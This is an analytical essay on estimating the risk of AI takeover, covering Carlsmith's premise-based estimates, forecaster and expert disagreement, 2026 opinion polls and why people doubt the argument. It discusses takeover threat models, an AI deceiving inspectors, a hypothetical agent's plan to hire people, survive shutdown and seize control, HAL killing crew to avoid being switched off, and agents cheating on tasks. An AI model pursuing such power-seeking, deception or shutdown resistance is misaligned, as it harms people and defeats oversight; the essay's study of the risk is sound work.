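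Carlsmith's three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%) also came out at about 5%, but he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so this is a weak test of whether the number of premises affects the estimate. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, provided a better test by asking a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, to assess his original six premises. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when they estimated the conclusion directly. Part of that difference may arise only because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product. Still, it suggests that breaking the argument into premises can lower an estimate severalfold.

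Multiplying the probabilities of the steps isn't necessarily a mistake. Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do need many things to go right, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A commenter on his draft added that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a border clash leading to war.

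Trump's nomination is also weak evidence against the method. If a method gives a 2% chance to each of fifty events, one of them should happen. Yudkowsky had cited the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a terrible example. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional, and that he would like to see more cases before anyone called the approach a fallacy.

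### More than one way to lose control

The premises could also miss some routes. People might lose control through a takeover by one system, through several systems acting together, or through gradual disempowerment. If there were three independent routes with a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one of them happened would be

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

But routes to the same outcome are rarely independent. The total would be only 20% if all three required the same breakthrough and always happened together, and 60% if no two could happen together. The title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* implies that adding routes can mislead as easily as adding stages. For example, ten independent routes, each given a modest-sounding 10%, add up to a 65% chance that at least one happens.

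Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for the risk from power-seeking AI, since a lab might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident. He doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. If he is right, they could at most double his estimate. Any risk from gradual disempowerment would be additional, because his estimate covers only systems that seek power.

A more radical reply is that survival is the outcome that depends on many steps. Soares, writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists things that have to go right. Researchers must spot every lethal problem in time, their employers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, and no rival can rush ahead. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the related complaint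 that the premises are framed around whether people avoid a catastrophe, when they could be framed around whether people ever reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the same fallacy in reverse. He conceded that his conditions are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others, and said that his pessimism depends on the world not being competent. Carlsmith had already pointed out a different weakness in a shorter list of this kind, which is that people might survive even if some of its conditions aren't met. That list required 20 years of preparation (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a careful research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. A commenter on Soares's list objected that it leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat everyone.

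### Do the obstacles add up?

Critics of takeover stories, such as Steckler with his list of military obstacles, argue that an AI would have to overcome a series of difficulties and that each one lowers its chance of success. Pointing out the multiple-stage fallacy only partly answers this argument.

This answer works when one ability overcomes several obstacles. An AI that can deceive one inspector can probably deceive the next, so five inspectors are not five independent chances of catching it. If each inspector had an independent 50% chance of catching it, it would get past all five about 3% of the time. If they all relied on the same flawed test, it would get past them half the time.

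The answer is much weaker where the obstacles differ in kind. Deceiving inspectors doesn't solve the problems of connecting a grounded helicopter to the internet, building enough robots to run the power stations or keeping a thousand paid helpers quiet. An extremely capable AI might solve them all, but then the argument depends on how much capability can do in the physical world, which the critics dispute.

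Correlation between the steps also helps both sides. In the example with two kinds of world, the steps nearly always fail together if AI is easy to control. The argument therefore depends less on each separate step than on whether AI is easy or hard to control. Even if a low product of the steps' probabilities is unreliable, that is no reason to think AI is hard to control.

### How far apart are the experts?

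In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on threats to humanity. *The Extinction Tournament* compares the results with an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the total chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 16%. The superforecasters' figure was roughly 1%, and the subject experts' was about 6%. Participants rated AI the most likely cause. For AI alone, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. The organizers had hoped that the groups would persuade one another, but one participant later said there was barely any arguing in his subgroup.

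In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance.

More discussion hasn't resolved the disagreement. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

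The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*

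Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's figure alongside others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

These numbers measure different things. Amodei's outcome could include disasters that leave people in charge. Extinction is a more extreme outcome than lasting AI control, so someone who gives extinction 10% might give loss of control considerably more. But Axios says such estimates also cover people using AI as a weapon, which requires no takeover. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, while Carlsmith's covers 49 years. Axios adds that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

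Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it "without more robust alignment". He therefore thinks steps 4 to 7 are likely once the first three have happened, but he didn't say in his statement how likely those three are.

None of these groups is a neutral sample. People who fear AI are more likely to work on making it safe, so a survey of safety researchers will overstate the level of worry. Some observers suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, weeks before it was due to sell shares to the public. But Coxon said in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Superforecasters have less of a stake, but they earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within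 a few years.

### Where the worried and the sceptical part ways

The best evidence on which steps divide people is Good Judgment's exercise, because the forecasters answered Carlsmith's own questions.

| Carlsmith's premise | Steps of the chain | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable planning systems are possible by 2070 | 1 capability, 2 goals | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 2 goals | 80% | 90% |
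| Safe versions are much harder to build | 3 mismatch, 4 power | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 4 power | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 6 failed resistance, 7 lasting control | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | none | 95% | 40% |
| Product | | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were together twice as likely as Carlsmith did: that companies would be able to build such systems, would have reason to, and would find them hard to make safe. Their estimates also implied a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. But they expected people to stop the damage there. They put the chance that such a disaster would go on to disempower people at 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. That difference lowers their final estimate eightfold, more than the difference on any other premise.

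The gap on the last premise comes partly from a disagreement about values. Thorstad mentions that someone might think humanity's successors could be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith regards this premise as more a matter of philosophy than of forecasting. Overall, he revised his views only a little toward the superforecasters' views, because he didn't find their written arguments very persuasive.

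Other sceptics doubt earlier steps in the argument. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects estimates from a dozen readers. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the premise that safe versions are much harder to build and 0.5% to disempowerment, and put the overall risk at about one in five million. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave the same two premises 75% and 95%, and put the overall risk at 65%. Others doubted the timing. The philosopher David Wallace, for example, gave only a 10% chance that the necessary systems would be possible by 2070, and put the overall risk at 2%.

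AI has since improved much faster than most of these forecasters assumed, which affects the estimates of the three kinds of sceptic very differently. If the first premise is now certain and Wallace's other numbers stay the same, his estimate rises from 2% to about 17%. If the first two premises are certain, Carlsmith's original estimate rises from 5% to 10%. The superforecasters' estimate rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because they already thought companies would probably build such systems.

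Their later numbers might change, however. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give people much better odds if the technology arrived after 2070, since they would have longer to prepare. If he is right, faster progress also makes steps 3 and 6 more likely, and even the superforecasters would have a reason to revise their 5%. Wallace, by contrast, suspected that nobody could build such systems without learning much about how their goals work. If so, the early arrival of these systems should make step 3 less likely.

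## What does the public believe, and which steps does it doubt?

By the autumn of 2026, several polls had found that most Americans worried that AI could seriously harm or even destroy humanity. Their reasons, though, mostly have little to do with the chain of steps in this argument. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which most of 402 Americans disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world", but the researchers, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, had collected those answers in June 2023.

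### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a poll for the news outlet Politico. The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. The risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity was "almost certain" according to 17%, "significant" according to 20% and moderate according to 26%. About half thought AI leaders who warn of this risk believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

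Both questions are about the end of humanity, which a person could cause by using AI as a weapon. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) covers a risk closer to the one in this argument. Most Americans in its poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). This is weak evidence of what they believe about an AI takeover, because people have many other reasons to want AI to slow down. For example, in a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026) in April, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation.

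The September polls also came soon after news of the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls by AI executives for a slowdown, so some of the worry may fade as coverage declines.

### How much the wording matters

A few months earlier, the magazine The Argument had polled voters with a differently worded question and found a much lower figure. It asked whether human extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

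| Poll | People questioned | Belief or worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

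These answers are consistent. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, like the median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues, can say both that they are concerned and that extinction is unlikely. The 73% therefore includes many people who don't expect the conclusion to come true.

Even polls that use the word "likely" get different results. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Three years later, The Argument's figure was 27%, although people had heard far more about the danger by then. The word "somewhat" may explain part of the difference. The other causes on YouGov's list may also have affected the answers, since 62% said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 25% said the same of an alien invasion.

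Some survey questions are hard to answer no to. In September 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. 63% said yes and 17% said no (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). Almost any powerful technology could be used dangerously, so people can say yes without holding a strong view about AI. The order of the questions can also affect the answers, since someone who has just answered five questions about AI disasters may be more worried when they reach the sixth.

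People who expect extinction also rarely treat AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said extinction was likely, and 25% of all voters said so but did not name AI as one of their two top issues. Only about one in 13 of the voters who expected extinction therefore named AI. The others may not hold the belief firmly, or they may think politicians can't do anything about it.

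### What has changed since 2023

Americans were already divided in 2023. In January, 55% of the 805 people in a Monmouth University telephone survey said they were worried about an existential threat from AI, according to a list of surveys by AI Impacts. In April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two strongest answers. The study that Hedrih describes, by Guingrich and Graziano, is an outlier. It had a much smaller sample of people who take online surveys for money, and one of its two groups chatted with a chatbot just before answering.

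The increase since then has come almost entirely from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Other polls show a similar gap. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. In a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

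The gap may be new. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024 Democrats had more confidence than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. Liberals and conservatives have presumably heard about the same incidents, so if only liberals became more worried, many people are probably judging the messengers as well as the evidence. Trump, for example, has dismissed the warnings.

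British opinion has moved in the same direction. YouGov (2023), which had asked the question for six years, recorded a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern was growing again after a week of public warnings. AI Impacts also lists an online survey from early 2023 with 4,000 responses. Americans and Europeans in that survey overwhelmingly agreed that AI needs careful management, but people can agree with that without believing any of steps 3 to 7.

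### Fear of people with AI

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were chosen by 52% and AI agents by 33%. The question made people choose, so many of the 52% may fear both. But the result suggests that the more common fear is misuse, which requires AI to be powerful (step 1, capability) but doesn't require it to have goals of its own (steps 2 to 4).

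People's own explanations are consistent with this. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) drew on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it and that governments don't regulate it enough. People who give the first reason think AI is unsafe because it isn't capable enough, whereas the argument starts with an AI more intelligent than people.

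Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 study for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian surveillance ranked highest. Handing more and more control to AI ranked seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth, just above low-quality AI content. So gradual disempowerment seems to worry people at least as much as superintelligence, the scenario closest to a takeover, although the averages in the middle of the list are too close for the exact order to mean much.

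In the same study, people who worried about any one problem tended to worry about all the others. Those who worried about AI copying artists' work, for example, also tended to worry about armed drones. A single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This is a reason for caution about every poll of this kind, because someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may be expressing a general unease about AI rather than a judgement about goals and power.

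### The doubters' reasons, sorted by step

The best evidence about which steps people reject comes from a study of why people disagreed with a public statement on AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new group of 1,101 Americans on a survey website whether they agreed, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* classifies the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could contain several reasons. The right-hand column shows where each reason fits in the chain.

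| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Step it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | none |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | none in particular |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 1 capability, for now |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 3 mismatch or 6 failed resistance |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | none |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 1 capability, 2 goals or 4 power |
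| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | none |
| AI has no body | 0.6% (two people) | 5 human hands |

The most common reason is compatible with the whole chain, since a person can think that climate change is more urgent and still accept all seven steps. The statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war also encouraged this answer, and many people replied that AI was not as bad as those. Younger people gave this reason much more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

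The people who denied that AI would cause extinction often gave no argument. Some of them might still accept step 7 (lasting control), which doesn't require extinction. One thought the real danger was governments using AI on their own citizens, which is another example of the fear of misuse.

"Not yet" is the most common reason that clearly concerns a step, and events have weakened it most. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Another thought that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". Fewer people could say these things about today's AI agents. Even in 2023, the "not yet" argument was about timing and didn't explain why AI would stay harmless.

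Many people still doubt the full form of step 1. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people, but not better. When YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals in ten years, 44% expected it to be better at creating software, but only 34% at scientific research. The polls are separate, but 34% is so far below Quinnipiac's 73% that many people who worry about human survival probably don't expect AI to outperform scientists. Those people can't have reached their worry through this argument, because it requires step 1.

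The answers about control combine two different objections. Some people denied step 3, writing that AI will "only do as programed", which overlooks the role of training. Another denied step 6, asking why people couldn't just shut off the computer. The second objection is much better and is close to the superforecasters' main doubt, but among the public it accounts for only part of the 8.8%.

A few of the answers about capability were really about motives. One person thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it has no emotions, but step 4 (power) doesn't depend on emotions. Hardly anyone raised the philosophers' objection that an AI might find power useful and still not seek much of it.

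These percentages are rough. The sample was young, with a median age of 30, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population. It also warns that people may not know why they disagree, and may invent a reason when asked.

### Ten steps on Twitter

In 2023 a blogger used a more direct method, asking people on Twitter which step of a simple plan would fail. The blogger asked them to assume most of steps 1 to 4 of the argument. In the scenario, a superintelligent agent is loose on the internet and wants everyone dead. It can copy itself, but it can't make itself smarter or invent fundamentally new technology. Its plan has ten steps, which include earning money, getting people to do things for it, preventing rival superintelligences, surviving attempts to shut it down and taking control.

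Respondents doubted preventing rivals the most, with 48.6% thinking it would probably fail and 43.7% thinking it would probably work. Preventing rivals belongs to step 6 of the chain, because people could use a rival AI to resist. Overall, 34.1% thought the agent would probably succeed, and 49.1% thought it wouldn't.

Respondents who doubted one of the later steps mostly doubted all of them. About a third expected humanity to survive even after the agent had taken control of the world and automated everything it needed. They seem to have rejected the whole scenario, and if so, asking them which step fails can't reveal much. People who answer polls about superintelligence on Twitter are also far from typical, so the figures don't show what the public thinks.

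### Has anyone tested belief in step 5?

None of these surveys of the public included a question on whether an AI could get people to work for it. The closest question is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March that has almost the same title as the later September poll. In the March poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule, while 15% said they would be willing.

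That question is about what people would do themselves, not what they think an AI could get others to do. Even so, 15% of American adults is roughly 40 million people, far more than an AI would need. Fewer than 80% might refuse a real offer, since Luna, the agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, filled its jobs within weeks.

The little other evidence suggests that most doubters object to a step other than step 5. Only two of the 342 people in the Rethink Priorities study mentioned that AI has no body. The Twitter respondents were more confident that the agent could get people to do things for it than that it could earn money. But people may not have objected only because they had not thought about how software would act in the physical world. A pollster could find out whether they doubt this step by describing an AI with a bank account and asking how many people it could hire, first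 for harmless errands and then for work that would hurt the people doing it.

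## Why is the conclusion hard to accept, and what changes minds?

People who reject the argument don't always know why. Most of the people who have tried to explain their rejection accept the argument, and their explanations are largely psychological, such as fear of death or a poor feel for rapid growth. These explanations can't settle whether the argument is right, because its conclusion could be false even if fear of death makes some people reject it. A doubter could just as well ask what makes supporters believe the argument.

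### Too many steps at once

In 2007 Yudkowsky used the term "inferential distance" for the number of steps a listener has to take before a claim makes sense. He suggested that people evolved in small bands where everyone knew much the same things, so one step was nearly always enough, and that people still expect it to be. A speaker who starts seven steps away from what the listener knows therefore sounds mad, and thinks the listener is slow for not following.

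Someone who knows AI as a program that answers questions has not yet learned about agents, training or instrumental goals. If they hear that AI might take control of people, they have to interpret the claim as something familiar, such as a sales pitch or a story about an evil robot.

The evolutionary part is a guess, but research on other subjects supports the claim that speakers overestimate how much they get across. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out famous tunes and expected listeners to recognize half of them. The listeners recognized 3 out of 120. The evidence about AI is only suggestive, and includes a survey at Harvard described below. The distance matters most for step 4 (power), which makes little sense to anyone who hasn't accepted step 2 (goals).

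A speaker can use this explanation to excuse any failure to persuade, even when the argument is bad. The explanation also can't account for Thorstad and Gallow, who know every step of the argument and still reject much of it.

### A tool that only obeys

In a Rethink Priorities survey, one doubter wrote that AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". Another reasoned that companies must have exact control over their systems, because chatbots refuse to produce illegal or sexual content. Both denied step 3 (mismatch). Their view fits most people's experience of computers, since a spreadsheet follows its formulas. The point about chatbots is reasonable, because the refusals usually work. But similar training has also produced agents that cheat on their tasks, so it doesn't give companies exact control.

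If this picture came from the way people talk about machines, more human-sounding language might change it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said the systems "think" and "make decisions", while others described how the systems work mechanically and what companies do with them. Across both kinds of system, the wording made little or no difference to nearly all the answers, including those about people losing control. The experiment tested only a single sitting, so years of such language could still have an effect.

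### Robots and malice

The word "robot" comes from a 1920 Czech play, *R.U.R.*, in which angry artificial workers kill most of humanity. Many films have told similar stories, but the argument doesn't depend on AI being angry or having a metal body. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such films help people imagine losing control but also lead them to group the danger with superhero villains.

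There is little evidence that films cause much of the disbelief. Fewer than 3% of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities study dismissed the idea as science fiction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard messages about AI risk. The August groups brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other titles, but they found the danger more plausible than the July groups did. The August script included an admission that the idea sounded like Hollywood.

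Some films are also closer to the argument than their reputation suggests. In *2001*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew because it concludes that their plan to switch it off endangers the mission, which is step 4. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer built to prevent war takes control by threatening people with missiles, and they carry out its orders. Films may therefore make step 4 easier to believe, though often for the wrong reason. They probably make step 5 (human hands) harder to believe, because a viewer who expects an army of robots will be reassured to see none.

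### The demand for a story

Many listeners reasonably ask exactly how a takeover would happen, but the answer can mislead both sides. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated why in 1983. They had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The forecasters gave the second event more than three times the probability of the first, although it can't happen unless the first does. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

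Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI gains control in some way or other. A storyteller adds a company, a method and a country, each with a 30% chance of being right. The story then has a probability of

$$0.20 \times 0.30^3 \approx 0.005$$

or about half a percent. Someone who finds the story more convincing than the bare claim has made the same mistake as the forecasters. But a critic who refutes the story has removed only half a percentage point of the original 20.

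Tversky and Kahneman were not studying beliefs about AI. People mostly want a story for steps 5 and 6 (failed resistance), where they are most curious about how it would happen. Steckler objects to such stories because he expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss dramatic takeover scenarios. He thinks advocates would do better to talk about poorly controlled military AI, since many of the remedies are the same. This is one former officer's judgement, and he hasn't tested it.

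### Growth that people underestimate

Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person five hours, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years it will have doubled six times, to 320 hours. Someone who expects it to grow by five hours every four months will predict 35 hours.

Experiments on topics other than AI have found that people, including highly educated ones, usually underestimate exponential growth. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes forecasts of fast AI progress feel unrealistic, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of their psychological explanations applies to AI.

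This bias would mainly affect the timing of step 1 (capability). It leads people to misjudge growth that really is exponential, but it isn't evidence that AI progress will stay exponential. A rabbit population stops doubling when it runs out of grass, and a person who distrusts the extrapolation may expect AI to reach a similar limit. Naam's calculations give that expectation some support for real tasks.

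### Thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death cling to what they already believe and avoid the message that reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, triggers this defensive reaction.

The theory has problems. A large multi-laboratory replication published in 2022 failed to find one of its central effects. Many people also seem able to state the conclusion calmly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53% of 1,770 American adults said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

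Avoidance could better explain why so few of them do anything about it. SmarterArticles describes a hypothetical reader who sees a researcher's warning about human extinction and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. But people also carry on as normal if they think they can't change anything, or if they never firmly believed it.

Fear of death doesn't bear on any of the seven steps. The argument concludes with lasting AI control, which people might survive, so an advocate worried about this reaction could make the argument without mentioning death.

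### Warnings from the people who sell it

Axios reported that some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing. There is direct evidence that this kind of distrust matters. In July 2026, Engagious tested a message that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. A poll covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

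Independent experts may not persuade people either. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey in which an appeal to expert opinion raised people's estimates of the danger less than any other argument did. Participants may still have trusted the experts. As a reader pointed out, the appeal mentioned experts who put the chance of human extinction at about 5%, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so the average participant would have lowered their estimate by deferring to the experts.

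People have good reason to discount a company's claims about the power of its own product. But warnings about that power also invite regulation and may frighten customers, which makes them an odd way to advertise, and Coxon had resigned before he gave his warning. Distrust matters most for steps 1 and 3, because outsiders can't inspect unreleased models or see how companies train them. It matters much less for step 4, because anyone can check the reasoning without trusting a company.

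### Why doubt can be reasonable

A person can reasonably be more confident that a conclusion is false than that each step leading to it is true. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that the runner Achilles could never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because whenever Achilles reached the place where the tortoise had been, it would have moved a little further on. Zeno's listeners were right to reject his conclusion, although mathematicians took many centuries to say clearly what was wrong with the argument.

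Long abstract arguments deserve particular suspicion because nothing corrects them along the way. An engineer who makes a mistake halfway through a design often finds out when a part doesn't fit, but someone reasoning from capability to lasting control gets no such signal. A word such as "goal" or "power" can change its meaning slightly between steps. Thorstad's main complaint about step 4 is that advocates make this kind of mistake when they argue that power is useful and then conclude that machines will seize it.

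Non-experts have a further reason for caution, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had read books of crank ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, his finding an argument convincing was little evidence that it was true. He thought most people who ignore clever arguments for strange conclusions are right to do so.

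This can be put into numbers. Suppose a listener thinks, before hearing an argument, that there is a 5% chance it is sound. If it is sound, there is a 90% chance that it will seem convincing. If it is flawed, a skilled advocate can still make it seem convincing to a non-expert 60% of the time. After being convinced, the listener should put the chance that it is sound at

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 0.07$$

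so a persuasive talk should raise their estimate only from 5% to 7%. An expert who is fooled by just 10% of flawed arguments should go from 5% to 32%. Both may have found the talk equally convincing.

Predictions of disaster also have a poor record. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. One person in the Rethink Priorities study remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Someone who has heard many such warnings and seen none come true has some reason to trust the people who give them less.

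That record is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. No living person could have seen a prediction of human extinction come true, so we would see a perfect record of failure whether the risk was small or moderately large. Also, some disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. For example, governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer began to recover. But neither reason applies to a prediction like Ehrlich's, which gave a date for a disaster short of extinction and proved wrong.

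Some people who know the subject well still reject the conclusion. Franzen, who has reported on technology for nearly 20 years and likes AI, gives two reasons in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs of their own. He is more worried about people using AI to harm one another. His first reason contradicts step 3, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a direct reply to it, because skill at reaching goals doesn't guarantee good goals. His second reason, which challenges step 6, is a better objection, but it depends mainly on whether people could rely on those AIs.

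A non-expert who defers to experts won't put the danger at zero, because the median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put it at about 5%. A listener who can't check the argument can reasonably refuse to rearrange their life because of it and still want someone competent to check it. Most people treat fire regulations this way. They have never studied how fires spread and don't expect one tonight, but they would object if nobody inspected the building.

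### What makes people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in October 2025 and published it in November. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In an online survey, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

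Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But some theme then has to come last, even if all 18 messages would have moved people. The researchers asked which message would prompt action, so the test doesn't measure whether anyone believed the existential ones or would really have signed a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme, and one odd message about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the average for mental health. The researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they were looking for a message to campaign with.

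People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. But Engagious found that people supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants a particular law may not need to persuade anyone of the seven steps.

### What changes belief

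Brief arguments hardly change people's beliefs. In the main round of its survey, AI Impacts asked 500 people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. It then showed each of them one of eleven short arguments and asked again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3%. One of the eleven was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, though it did poorly at raising their estimates.

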